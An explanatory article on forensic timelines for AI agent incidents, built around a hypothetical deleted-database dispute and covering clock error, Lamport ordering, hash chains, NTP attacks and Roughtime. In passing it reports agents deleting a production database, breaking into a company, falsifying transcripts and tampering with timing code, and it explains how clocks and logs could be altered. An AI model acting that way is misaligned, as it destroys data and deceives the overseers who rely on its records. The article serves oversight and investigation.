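# Trustworthy timelines for AI agent incidents

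## What an incident timeline has to prove

An incident timeline lists, in order, the events that led to some harm, with a time for each event as far as the evidence allows. Accident investigators compile timelines from flight recorders, and forensic examiners compile them from logs, the running records that software keeps of its own activity. AI agents pose a particular difficulty because the software that runs an agent usually also writes the log, often on a machine that the agent itself could change. Laws now require such logs in some settings, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the logging article of the EU AI Act does not name the records that would settle a given dispute.

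### The agent, its harness and the other record-keepers

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A large language model picks each step, but it only produces text, so a surrounding program called the harness does everything else. The harness puts the instructions and the user's request into a list of messages and sends the list to the model. If the reply names a tool, such as a program that runs a command or sends an email, the harness runs it, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a limit on steps.

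The transcript is the harness's record of one such run, including its messages, tool calls and tool outputs. It is distinct from the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a transcript can end with the agent saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) makes a similar distinction for forensic work. A tool log can establish what the agent submitted and what came back, but the agent's accompanying explanation is evidence only that the agent gave that explanation.

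Several parties hold some trace of a run. The operator (the organisation that runs the harness) has the transcript. The model provider receives every message list and returns every reply, so it can keep its own copy, though perhaps not for long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. A mail gateway or payment service that the agent calls logs the requests it receives, and the system that the agent finally acts on, such as a database server, logs the change. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep timestamps and session identifiers with all of this material, so that an investigator can match an entry to its context. Some evidence still disappears, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns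 that text planted to manipulate an agent may exist only before or during the run.

### The deleted database

In a hypothetical dispute, an operator runs an agent that maintains customers' databases, and the agent deletes one. Three log lines survive.

| Log | Recorded time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, entry 4812 | 14:02:10.2 | approval received |
| Harness, entry 4813 | 14:02:10.9 | delete sent |
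| Database server | 14:02:08.6 | database deleted |

The operator says that a human approved the deletion first. The customer says that the approval is an invention, written in afterwards.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a design for agent logs that expose tampering, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) start from a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze. They expect an inquiry into such an event to determine, among other things, whether a human had approved the action.

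### What a clock reading means

The deletion is recorded as happening 2.3 seconds before the harness sent the command for it. A server cannot carry out a command it has not received, so something in the three lines is wrong. The simplest explanation is that the two machines' clocks disagreed.

A recorded time is a clock reading. Lamport (1978) observes in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* that when we say something happened at 3:15, we mean that it happened after our clock read 3:15 and before it read 3:16. That clock is usually the machine's wall clock, which gives the date and time of day and which software or an administrator can set forward or back. Computers also have a clock that counts only elapsed time, typically from start-up. Corrections do not make it jump, so the difference between two readings reliably measures duration, but a single reading can't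 be compared with readings from another machine or from after a restart. If the harness took both times from the wall clock and the clock was corrected between them, the 0.7 seconds between approval and command may also be wrong.

Clock offset is the difference between the time a clock shows and the true time, or between the times two clocks show. It grows if nobody corrects it. Lamport put the rate error of a typical crystal-controlled clock at no more than about one part in a million. Two such clocks, one running fast and one running slow, could drift 2.3 seconds apart in just under two weeks, and ordinary computer clocks often drift faster.

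For this reason a careful investigator replaces each recorded time with an interval between the earliest and latest true times at which the event could have happened, given the clock's error. If both clocks were within half a second of true time, the entries put the deletion between 14:02:08.1 and 14:02:09.1 and the sending of the command between 14:02:10.4 and 14:02:11.4. The command can't have been sent after the deletion it caused, so at least one entry's time is not the time of the event it describes. If the harness clock could instead have been off by up to three seconds, the command was sent between 14:02:07.9 and 14:02:13.9. The intervals then overlap, and the command could have been sent before the deletion. Whether the three lines look suspicious therefore depends on the clock error, which none of them records.

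### Order without clocks

Lamport's paper also shows how to establish order without consulting a clock at all. It defines a relation between events, happened-before, usually written with an arrow, by three rules:

1. Within a single process (one program's sequence of steps), a → b whenever b comes later in the sequence than a.
2. Between processes, a → b whenever a program sends a message at a and another program receives it at b.
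3. Arrows link up into chains: a → b and b → c together give a → c.

The arrow means that the earlier event could have influenced the later one. Lamport calls two events concurrent when no arrow runs either way, meaning that neither could have affected the other. Concurrent events can happen at different times. In a later comment on the paper, Lamport traced the idea to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have influenced the other.

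The database case involves two machines, one running the harness and the other the database server. The harness receives an approval (a) and then sends the delete command (b). The server receives the command and deletes the database (c). Rule 1 gives a → b and rule 2 gives b → c, so by rule 3 the approval happened before the deletion, whatever the clocks read. The server might also have started a routine backup a moment before the deletion. No message connects the backup with the approval, so those two are concurrent, and an investigator could tell which came first only with good clocks.

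The same reasoning gives a minimum difference between the two clocks. If the harness clock is x seconds ahead of the server's, the harness sent the command at 14:02:10.9 minus x by the server's clock. That must be earlier than the deletion at 14:02:08.6, so x is more than 2.3. The approval then came before 14:02:07.9 on the server's clock, at least 0.7 seconds before the deletion. On this reading, the odd timestamps are not evidence against the operator.

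But the reading assumes that the approval really happened at that point in the harness's sequence, which the customer denies. It also assumes that an entry's time is the time of the event. Lamport notes that what counts as an event is partly a matter of choice, since "receipt" of a message might mean the moment a signal reaches the processor or the later moment when a program handles it. Similarly, "delete sent" could mark when the command left or when the harness wrote the line some seconds later.

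Lamport's numbering scheme for events, described in the same paper, guarantees that if a → b then a gets the lower number, but a lower number does not prove that a could have influenced b. Logs can also miss the order of two events when the link between them lies outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The second request may get the earlier timestamp because the call took place outside the system. Similarly, if the operator's manager approved the deletion over the telephone, the logs can't establish that the approval came first.

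### Five claims that sound alike

Both sides in the dispute would probably describe it as an argument about when the approval happened. It is really an argument about several claims, and people readily offer proof of one as if it were proof of another:

1. The record existed by a certain time.
2. The record did not exist before a certain time.
3. Event A preceded event B.
4. The record is true.
5. The set of records is complete.

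To show that entry 4812 existed by a certain time, the operator needs a latest-time proof. Someone outside its control must have received the entry, or a fingerprint of it, and recorded when. If an outsider received it at 14:05, the customer can't allege that the operator made up the approval the following week, after the complaint arrived, but could still allege that the entry was added at 14:03.

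An earliest-time proof shows that a record was written after a certain moment. The record has to contain something nobody could have known before then, as a hostage photograph includes that day's newspaper. For example, if entry 4812 contained a random number that a public service issued at 14:02:00, nobody could have prepared the entry that morning as a generic approval. On its own, an earliest-time proof can't rule out backdating, because anyone can copy an old number into a new record. Combined with a latest-time proof, it shows that the record was written between two times, and the closer those times are, the more precisely the record is dated.

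An incident timeline puts events in order, and the dates of records are only indirect evidence of that order. Showing that one event happened before another requires either a chain of cause and effect from the first to the second, of the kind Lamport described, or clock readings whose uncertainty intervals do not overlap.

An entry can be correctly dated and still be false. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the records that harnesses write, uses "seal" for any check value or signature that a harness computes over its own log. A seal shows that nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it, but the seal still verified when the researchers made a harness write false entries. An investigator can test an entry's truth by comparing it with a record of the same event from a party with separate knowledge of it. Zhao and colleagues work through a constructed case similar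 to the database dispute. An agent emails a document to an outside address, and the agent's own chat interface has logged a confirmation under an employee's account. The firm's policy requires a prior grant from an authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, and that server has no such grant. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the email broke the policy, provided the server's log is complete. The logged confirmation shows only that the interface recorded one.

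Entry 4812, "Approval received", is weaker still because it does not name the approved command and might refer to some other step. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log of actions cannot establish whether authority was valid when it was used unless the log also records the scope of that authority, when it began and whether anyone had revoked it.

Completeness means that no event is missing from the record. Auditors have long distinguished it from occurrence, which means that the recorded events really happened, and Zhao and colleagues apply the distinction to agents. In one version of the email case, the agent's signed log verifies and lists three external emails, but the mail gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The signed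 log can't show which of these happened. The harness log in the database dispute has the same limit. Entries 4812 and 4813 are numbered consecutively, but if a person first refused the deletion and the harness never recorded the refusal, the numbering would still have no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of their recorder, which protects only the events that reach it. Testing for completeness requires an outside record, written by a party that neither the agent nor its harness controls.

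### Digests, signatures and Merkle trees

The fingerprint in a latest-time proof is usually a digest, the short fixed-length output of a hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whatever the size of the input. Changing the input changes the digest, and a sound hash function makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest. The operator can therefore give an outsider the digest of its log at 14:05 without revealing the contents. If the operator later produces a log with that digest, it is the log as it stood at 14:05.

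To create a digital signature, the signer combines a digest of the data with a private key to produce a value that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. It shows the time of signing only if the signer included the time, had an accurate clock, and had no reason to lie.

A Merkle tree lets one digest stand for many records. For a log of eight entries, software computes a digest of each entry, then joins the digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair. Repeating the pairing reduces the eight digests to four, then two, then a single root. To prove that entry 5 is under that root, its holder supplies three digests: those of entry 6, the pair 7 and 8, and the first four entries together. The checker uses them with entry 5 to recompute the root and confirms that it matches. Each doubling of the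 log adds only one digest to the proof, so a log of 8,192 entries needs thirteen. The operator could prove that entry 4812 belongs to a log whose root an outsider already holds, without showing the court its other customers' entries.

### Who might have interfered

How much anyone can rely on this evidence depends on what the people and machines that produced it could do. Three levels of threat cover most disputes.

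The mildest case is an honest mistake. Clocks drift, software writes entries late, and some entries never get written. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made, because the harness had rejected the replies containing them and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. They also compared 365 unaltered records from five harnesses with an outside ledger, and found 33 that looked orderly and complete but would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

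A more serious threat is an operator who edits logs. The operator has access to the files and often to the signing keys, and after an incident it may have a motive. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating groups of agents, starts from the premise that "the record is produced by the suspects". One of its adversaries is a "colluding recorder", who can omit, reorder or fabricate entries. The paper holds that no defence can defeat this adversary within one organisation's systems, and that the most anyone can do is make the falsified record inconsistent with records held elsewhere. If the customer's own staff administer the database server, the time 14:02:08.6 also comes from an interested party.

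The hardest case is an agent that can change the machine it runs on. Pirch and colleagues studied four open-source assistants that people run on their own computers and that can install add-ons or modify their own code. In all four, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. An agent with that much power may control the transcript, the wall clock and the signing key, so the operator may be deceived too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, on a small scale. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept a limit known from older work on secure logging, which is that once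 an adversary controls the machine, no logging scheme can guarantee that new entries are true. It can only protect what the machine recorded before.

The harness log cannot settle the database dispute if the operator might edit logs or the agent might control its machine. A short proof by Zhao and colleagues applies to this case. Suppose that in one history a person approves the deletion and the agent then deletes the database. In another, the agent deletes it without approval, and an approval is added to the log afterwards. Both histories leave the same lines in the harness log. A rule based only on those lines must return the same verdict for both, so it will be wrong about one of them unless the verdict is "undecidable". The database server's log does not help, since its line about the deletion would also be the same in both. Establishing whether a human approved the deletion before it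 happened requires a record that would differ between the two histories.

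## Setting the clocks and checking them with NTP and Roughtime

The error in the two clocks determines whether the three log lines in the database dispute look suspicious. Most computers use the Network Time Protocol (NTP) to keep their clocks near true time by asking other computers for the time. NTP can usually keep a clock within hundredths of a second of true time and estimates the remaining error, but it leaves nothing that an outsider could check a month later. Roughtime, a newer protocol, is accurate only to a second or so, but its servers sign their answers, and anyone can verify the signatures afterwards.

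### Asking a server for the time

An NTP client, the program that corrects a machine's clock, sends a request to an NTP server. The server takes its own time from a GPS receiver, an atomic clock or another NTP server. In *NTPv4 Specification*, Mills (2010) describes an exchange that yields four clock readings:

- T1: the client's clock when the request leaves
- T2: the server's clock when the request arrives
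- T3: the server's clock when the reply leaves
- T4: the client's clock when the reply arrives

From these the client computes two numbers:

offset = ½ × [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)]

delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

The delay is the time the two messages spent on the network, calculated as the client's total wait minus the time the server spent preparing its reply. The offset is how far the server's clock is ahead of the client's. T2 − T1 equals the offset plus the outward travel time, and T3 − T4 equals the offset minus the return travel time. If both trips took equally long, the travel times cancel when the two differences are added, and the sum is twice the offset.

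Suppose the harness machine sends a request soon after the incident, when its clock shows 14:05:00.000 (T1). By the server's clock, the request arrives at 14:04:57.620 (T2) and the reply leaves at 14:04:57.621 (T3). The reply arrives when the harness machine's clock shows 14:05:00.041 (T4). T2 − T1 is then −2.380 seconds and T3 − T4 is −2.420, so the offset is −2.400 and the harness machine's clock is 2.4 seconds ahead of the server's. The delay is 0.041 − 0.001 = 0.040 seconds. The harness machine can now set its clock back, or slow it down until it agrees with the server's.

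### How much error remains

The client cannot time the outward and return trips separately, so NTP assumes that they take equally long. Any difference between them causes an error in the offset, as the clock manufacturer Meinberg explains in *NTP Data Packet*. In the example, each trip took 20 milliseconds. If the request had taken 35 milliseconds and the reply 5, the server would have received the request at 14:04:57.635 and replied a millisecond later, and the reply would still have arrived at 14:05:00.041 by the client's clock. The calculated delay would still be 40 milliseconds, but the offset would be −2.385 seconds, which is 15 milliseconds wrong.

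The error is half the difference between the two trip times, so it can't exceed half the delay. A fast exchange is therefore more trustworthy than a slow one. The NTP client keeps its eight most recent measurements from each server and sorts them by delay, shortest first.

Mills adds an allowance called dispersion to the half-delay. It covers the limited precision with which each machine reads its clock, and the drift since the last measurement. By default the client assumes that its clock may drift by 15 parts per million, or about 1.3 seconds a day. Half the delay plus the dispersion is an upper limit on the client's error relative to the server. Just after a good exchange with a 40-millisecond delay, that limit is a little over 20 milliseconds. If the network connection then failed, the limit would pass one second after about 18 hours, the threshold at which Mills has the client stop treating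 a server as usable.

If the harness had saved this limit beside each of the three log lines, an investigator could have turned every recorded time into an interval without guessing. But the calculation depends on the server's own clock being right. *BigTime* (2026), a study of large time providers, checked the providers' clocks against four machines with GPS-synchronised clocks. The providers were generally accurate, but during one measurement three of Microsoft's servers were wrong by up to 50 milliseconds for several hours. An error of that size could reverse the apparent order of two tool calls a few milliseconds apart, though it makes no difference to a gap of 2.3 seconds.

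### Network Time Security

A basic NTP client can't verify that a reply came from the server it asked. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a remedy as RFC 8915, *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, by Franke, Sibold and colleagues. The protocol works in two stages.

First, the client opens an encrypted connection to a key server over TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and checks the key server's certificate. The two sides derive secret keys, and the key server sends the client a supply of cookies, which are encrypted tokens. The key server then closes the connection. Each NTP request the client sends to the time server carries one cookie and an authentication tag, a check value computed with the secret keys. The time server recovers the keys from the cookie, so it doesn't need to keep a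 record of the client. It sends back an authenticated reply containing a new cookie.

When the reply passes its checks, the client knows which server produced it, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it answers this request rather than being a replay of an old reply. The client still doesn't know whether the server's clock was right. Ladd and Dansarie (2026) point out in *Roughtime* that Network Time Security (NTS) gives clients no way to observe whether servers behave correctly.

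NTS also doesn't fully protect against an attacker on the network path, a limit the standard itself acknowledges, according to SecurityWeek. A delayed message is still authentic, and a delay in only one direction makes the outbound and return travel times unequal, which NTP can't measure. IETF's *Roughtime* (2022), an earlier draft of the Roughtime protocol, stated that no protocol can stop such delays. The delays lengthen the round trip, which gives the client a rough warning but no proof it could show to anyone else.

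A saved NTS exchange is also poor evidence, even when nothing went wrong. The client and the server hold the same secret keys, so the client could have computed a valid tag for any reply. The client can still use the tag to check a reply it receives, but the tag should not convince the customer in the database dispute, who cannot tell whether the client forged the reply.

Few time servers offer NTS. RDEM Systems' *Time servers in Europe* (2026) counted 217 machines offering it among 3,162 time servers in Europe on 25 October 2026, about 7 percent, and found none in 18 of the 40 countries covered. The company's *World map of NTP and NTS* lists NTS on 37 of 1,275 machines in North America and 17 of 646 in Asia. RDEM Systems runs about 8 percent of the European NTS machines and has an interest in the subject, but *BigTime* also found low adoption, with only Cloudflare offering NTS among the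 large providers it studied. An article quoted by the Hacker News commenter westurner reported that Canonical had switched to NTS in version 25.10 of its Ubuntu operating system, while ntpd, the reference NTP program, still did not support it. An investigator should therefore assume that a machine used plain NTP unless its configuration shows otherwise.

### Attacks that shift clocks

Researchers have shown repeatedly that outsiders could change the time on other people's machines. *Preventing Time Synchronization in NTP's Broadcast Mode* (2020) reviews the early work, much of it by Aanchal Malhotra and colleagues in 2016. Malhotra and Goldberg attacked broadcast mode, in which a server announces the time to many clients at once, and could leave a victim's clock stuck at a particular time. The ntpd developers patched this in version 4.2.8p6. Other attacks targeted ordinary requests and replies.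 Some of these worked from off the network path, where the attacker could send forged messages but not read the victim's traffic. Their effects ranged from shifting the clock by a large amount to cutting the client off from its servers.

SIDN, the registry for Dutch internet domains, explains in *Security flaws in Network Time Protocol make other (security) protocols vulnerable* that, as a precaution, NTP software commonly refuses any correction larger than 1,000 seconds, or about 16 minutes. Many clients also wait for between ten and a hundred responses before they adjust the clock. These precautions don't protect a machine that is starting up, particularly a small device with no hardware clock to keep time while the power is off, and they don't stop a series of small shifts. A limit of 1,000 seconds wouldn't help in the database dispute, where an error of three seconds is enough to change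 the account of what happened.

*The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (2020) also found that every type of NTP client it examined was vulnerable at start-up. A client usually looks up its time server's address by name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The researchers corrupted that lookup so that the client contacted their own server and accepted a shifted time. NTS would help, since the researchers' server could not present the right certificate. But certificates have start and end dates, so a client that doesn't know the time can't check them properly. Ladd and Dansarie give this as one reason for Roughtime.

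An attacker can also run time servers. Many machines take their time from the NTP Pool, a large collection of servers that volunteers contribute. Beverly and Rye (2026), in *On Borrowed Time*, gathered data on the pool for nine months and found more than 15,000 servers, active and inactive. They compared addresses, accounts and network connections, and found that only 19.7 percent of the active servers were fully independent of the others. They calculated that in 90 percent of countries an attacker would need ten malicious servers or fewer to receive most of the pool's traffic. *On Borrowed Time* measures how many clients such an attacker could reach, not how far each client's clock would move. A client that compares several servers or limits corrections might still reject a false time.

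*NTP Extention with Khronos* (RFC 9523; Rozen-Schiff, 2024) proposes a check that runs beside the normal NTP client and defends against attackers on the network path and dishonest servers. Khronos queries a random selection from a large set of servers, discards the highest and lowest answers, and compares the clock with the rest. This works as long as most of the selected servers are honest. The finding about independence is therefore a concern, because if one organisation runs a large share of the servers under different names, random selection gives less protection than the number of servers suggests.

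For an incident timeline, an outside attack of this kind is usually the less likely explanation, because the attacker would have needed a reason to move this machine's clock at that moment. An attack might also have left traces, such as a sudden change in the measured offset, an unfamiliar server in the client's records, or neighbouring machines whose clocks were wrong by the same amount.

### When the agent administers the machine

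All of these defences protect the time on its way to a machine, but not after it arrives. An administrator can set the wall clock directly and can stop or reconfigure the program that would correct it. An agent with administrator rights could therefore make the clock wrong even while NTS delivers authentic answers. It could also switch off Khronos, which runs on the same machine.

The client's own records have the same weakness. Saved offsets and delays help catch honest errors, but they are ordinary files, so an agent or operator that can edit the harness log can probably edit them too. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that some models had interfered with the timing code in tasks that scored them on speed.

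The obvious precaution is to limit the agent's rights by running it under an account that cannot change the clock, or inside a virtual machine whose host keeps a separate clock and log. If the agent had full control of the machine, an investigator needs evidence the machine could not have produced by itself, such as a signature made with a key held elsewhere.

### How Roughtime answers a request

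Roughtime began at Google. Its current specification is IETF draft 19, which Ladd and Dansarie completed in March 2026.

The client generates a nonce, a random 32-byte value that nobody could have predicted, and includes it in the request. If the signed answer depends on the nonce, the server must have produced the answer after the client chose the nonce, so nobody can pass off an old response as a new one.

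**The server gathers each batch of requests into a Merkle tree.** It signs only the root, because signing each answer separately would be slow. Each client receives that signature and a proof that its own request is in the tree. In *Scalable, Lie-Detecting Timeserving with Roughtime*, the developer int08h calculated the saving for Google's earlier version of the protocol. One 3 GHz processor core could make about 61,000 signatures a second, enough to answer 3.9 million requests a second in batches of 64. At that batch size, each client's proof contained six digests.

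**A Roughtime server signs a midpoint and a radius.** The midpoint is its clock reading when it processed the request, and the radius is its estimate of its own error in whole seconds. By signing, the server guarantees that the true time lay between midpoint minus radius and midpoint plus radius. The radius must be at least one second, so the interval is at least two seconds wide. A server with no information about leap seconds, the occasional one-second adjustments to world time, should use a radius of at least three seconds.

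**Each server signs its responses with a temporary key.** It also has a long-term key, whose public half the client already knows. The operator can keep the private half offline and use it only to sign a certificate for the temporary key, with the first and last times at which that key may sign. Someone who steals the temporary key can forge only responses dated between those times. However, they can still do this after the key expires, for example by making a false response today and dating it to last month, which matters for anyone relying on a saved response from a single server.

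The client then checks that the long-term key signed the certificate, that the midpoint falls within the certificate's dates, that the tree includes its own request, and that the temporary key signed the response. Ladd and Dansarie call a response that passes these checks "valid". The signature shows who gave the answer, but they stress that a valid response can still contain the wrong time.

Servers should also send a few deliberately defective responses, some with broken signatures and wrong times, so that careless client software fails early. They must not send a wrong time with a valid signature. An invalid signature in a response that an investigator finds in a saved file is therefore not a sign of misconduct.

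### Catching a server in a lie

To expose a wrong time, a client queries several servers in turn and links the requests. The first nonce is random. For each later request, the client hashes the entire previous response together with a new random value and uses the digest as the nonce. Since nobody could have known a response before the server signed it, each request must have come after the previous response. This order is an instance of Lamport's happened-before relation, and anyone can verify it without trusting the client.

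The true time can't run backwards along the chain. For any two responses, the earliest time that the first one allows must therefore be no later than the latest time that the second one allows. In Ladd and Dansarie's notation, for response i received before response j:

MIDP(i) − RADI(i) ≤ MIDP(j) + RADI(j)

MIDP is the midpoint and RADI is the radius. The client randomly picks at least three servers run by different parties and goes through them twice in the same order. Suppose it queries servers A, B and C, each gives a radius of one second, and B is ten minutes slow. The whole sequence takes about two seconds.

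| Query | Server | Midpoint | Earliest true time | Latest true time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 14:00:00 | 13:59:59 | 14:00:01 |
| 2 | B | 13:50:00 | 13:49:59 | 13:50:01 |
| 3 | C | 14:00:01 | 14:00:00 | 14:00:02 |
| 4 | A | 14:00:01 | 14:00:00 | 14:00:02 |
| 5 | B | 13:50:01 | 13:50:00 | 13:50:02 |
| 6 | C | 14:00:02 | 14:00:01 | 14:00:03 |

Responses 1 and 2 conflict. A's signed response puts the time at 13:59:59 or later, but B's, signed afterward, puts it at 13:50:01 or earlier. A or B signed a false time, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. Google's *Roughtime Ecosystem* also notes this limit.

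C's agreement with A shows the client that B was wrong. An outsider can't conclude this, because the chain proves only the order of the responses, not how long the client waited between them. If the client paused for ten minutes after B's response, B and C could both have been right and A alone wrong.

The second round rules this out. Response 3, from C, came before response 5, from B, and these two also conflict, as do responses 1 and 5, and 4 and 5. Every conflict involves B, so either B signed false times or both A and C did. The second round also catches an error that a single round would miss. If C had been ten minutes fast, its answer, the last in the first round, would have looked like the result of a long pause, but A's next answer would have conflicted with it.

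The client can put all six exchanges in a file that Ladd and Dansarie call a malfeasance report. It contains each request and response in full, the server's public key, and the random value used to make each nonce. Anyone can check the signatures and recompute the links. In July 2019, Seth Terashima attached such a chain to a message titled "Misbehaving server" on the *proto-roughtime* mailing list.

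The draft does not specify who should judge such reports or remove a bad server from the lists that clients use. Ladd and Dansarie suggest that an online forum of human reviewers might do both. Until such a body exists, a report proves the inconsistency but has no consequences.

### Which servers are running

Roughtime is still experimental. The IESG, which gives final approval to IETF standards, approved draft 19 of Ladd and Dansarie's document for publication as an Experimental RFC. The IETF's tracker listed it in the RFC Editor's queue on 30 March 2026, and it does not appear to have come out since then.

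Roughtime has few servers, and they don't all support the same drafts of the protocol. When April (2025) started the mailing-list thread *Up-to-date list of Roughtime servers?*, someone replied with a list of seven: two from the company ilimit, two from the Swedish network operator Netnod, and one each from Cloudflare, int08h and Tanner Ryan. The person who replied estimated that the servers were using three different drafts. In January 2026, Marcus Dansarie added that an eighth, roughtime.se, was still running but did not answer requests in formats older than draft 12. Ryan updated his server in April 2026 to support every draft up to 19. SIDN Labs (2026) runs another server as an experiment and advises users to add at least two more. Cloudflare updated the instructions for its server in August 2026.

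That is enough for a chain of three, but the client has to support a protocol version that each server also supports. The servers should also be independent. Dansarie, who speaks for roughtime.se, works for Netnod, so a cautious operator wouldn't count roughtime.se and Netnod as independent of each other. The software is not fully mature either. The documentation for the draft-13 version of *roughenough*, one of the main implementations, included a warning that it was not ready for production use.

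### What a saved chain proves about a log

Roughtime was designed to set clocks and has no direct means of attaching a time to data, but a client can use the nonce to do so, as Riechert (2021) observed in *Comparison to RFC 3161*. RFC 3161 is the standard for services designed to timestamp data. Adam Langley, one of Roughtime's creators, had already acknowledged that the nonce could be used this way in an exchange with the developer Peter Todd (Langley and Todd, 2016), and added that his team had no plans to do so.

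In the database dispute, the operator's harness could have taken a digest of its log at 14:05, mixed in a random value so that the digest revealed nothing, and used the result as the first nonce in a chain. If the first server then signed 14:05:01 with a radius of one second, the log existed by 14:05:02. This latest-time proof doesn't depend on the first server alone. Each later request contains a digest of the previous response, so every server in the chain in effect signs something that came after the log. One honest server is enough to give a sound upper limit, although the limit will be slightly later if that server is further along the chain.

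A response can also prove that an entry was written after a certain time. Suppose the harness had obtained one at 14:02:05, again with a radius of one second, and included its digest in entry 4812. Nobody could have written that entry before 14:02:04. If the harness then used the entry's digest as the nonce of a new request, and a server signed 14:02:20, the entry was complete by 14:02:21. The operator would have dated the entry to a 17-second window. More frequent requests would narrow the window, but with a radius of one second it could hardly be shorter than two seconds, and the chain would not show the order of entries inside it.

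The customer could still raise several objections. The harness might have made up the approval and written it at 14:02:10. The log might omit an earlier refusal. The operator might have committed to more than one version of the log and produced only the convenient one, since a Roughtime server publishes no list of what it has signed. Without such a public record, there may also be no other copy of the chain if the operator loses it.

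Roughtime evidence also weakens with age. The protocol uses the Ed25519 signature scheme, and Ladd and Dansarie accept that this version won't be secure once quantum computers can break Ed25519. A chain that must hold up in court in ten years would need a newer form of proof added while the old signatures are still secure.

A chain is also weaker evidence about the harness's clock than it first appears. Ladd and Dansarie give a formula for using a Roughtime measurement as a check on NTP. If the client's clock shows t, the measured difference from the server is δ, the measurement error is σ, and the clock may drift by φ for each of the d seconds since the measurement, then the true time lies between

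t − δ − σ − dφ and t − δ + σ + dφ.

With a radius of one second and a round trip of 40 milliseconds, σ is about 1.02 seconds. Three minutes later, drift at 15 parts per million has added less than 3 milliseconds, so the radius accounts for almost all of the error.

The formula assumes that nobody set the clock during those three minutes and that t is what the client's clock actually showed. The server signs its own time and doesn't receive the harness's clock reading. So the chain gives an outsider a reliable time to compare with t, but t itself still comes from the operator's machine.

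### The clocks in the dispute

Suppose the harness clock was accurate to within one second at 14:02 and the database server's clock to within 0.05 seconds. Suppose also that the log entries give the times of the events. The database server recorded the deletion at 14:02:08.6, so it happened no later than 14:02:08.65. The harness recorded the approval at 14:02:10.2, so it happened no earlier than 14:02:09.2. The deletion therefore came first by at least 0.55 seconds, and the operator's account is wrong.

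Clock error is also ruled out as an innocent explanation. The harness clock would have to be more than 2.3 seconds ahead of the server's, and two clocks this accurate could differ by at most 1.05 seconds. Entry 4813 must then be misleading in some other way. The harness may have written both lines late, in which case a real approval could still have come before the deletion. Or a different command may have deleted the database, or someone may have made up the entries.

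All of this depends on the one-second figure, which a Roughtime check could only just support. The recorded times of the approval and the deletion are 1.6 seconds apart, so the two clock errors must add up to less than that. If the harness's clock had agreed with a server whose radius was one second, the combined error would be about 1.07 seconds and the conclusion would hold. With a radius of three seconds, the intervals would overlap and the check would be inconclusive.

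The NTP exchange at 14:05 would lead to the opposite result, because it measured the harness clock as 2.4 seconds ahead. If the clock was also that far ahead at 14:02, the approval came at about 14:02:07.8 and the command left at about 14:02:08.5, a tenth of a second before the deletion, as the operator says. The customer could reply that someone moved the clock forward between 14:02 and 14:05 to produce this reading. A time server's signature would not refute that, because the only record of the clock's readings in those three minutes is on the harness's machine.

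## Fixing the order of events within one log

Roughtime can date a log entry to within a few seconds, but an agent may make several tool calls in one second. Software can record the order of such entries without a clock by numbering them and making each one depend on the one before. This gives the order in which the harness wrote the entries. Whether that matches the order of events depends on how the harness writes its log and who could have rewritten it.

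### Sequence numbers and hash chains

The harness in the database dispute numbers its entries, so a jump from 4812 to 4814 would show that one was missing. But anyone who can edit the file can also renumber it. A hash chain makes such changes harder to hide, because each entry contains the digest of the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls on a separate machine, chains its log of decisions like this:

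h(n) = SHA-256(h(n−1), n, e(n))

Here e(n) is the content of entry n, in one fixed format so that a stray space doesn't change the digest, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The log stores n, h(n−1) and h(n) with each entry. A three-entry log might look like this, with invented digests of three characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund requested | 000 | 7c1 |
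| 2 | supervisor refused | 7c1 | e94 |
| 3 | case closed | e94 | 2ab |

If someone changes "refused" to "approved" in entry 2, a checker will still find the digest of entry 1 correct. For entry 2 it will compute 5d0 where the log has e94, so verification will fail there. If that person had also replaced e94 with 5d0, entry 2 would pass, but verification would fail at entry 3, which still lists e94 as the previous digest.

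The editor could also correct entry 3. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who holds the whole chain can recompute the digests from any point to the end, and every check will then pass. Every digest from entry 2 onwards would change, with the last going from 2ab to, say, 91f. The change is detectable only if someone beyond the editor's reach has kept an old digest such as 2ab, perhaps by anchoring it in a public ledger. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that when the operator runs an append-only log, others still have to trust the operator.

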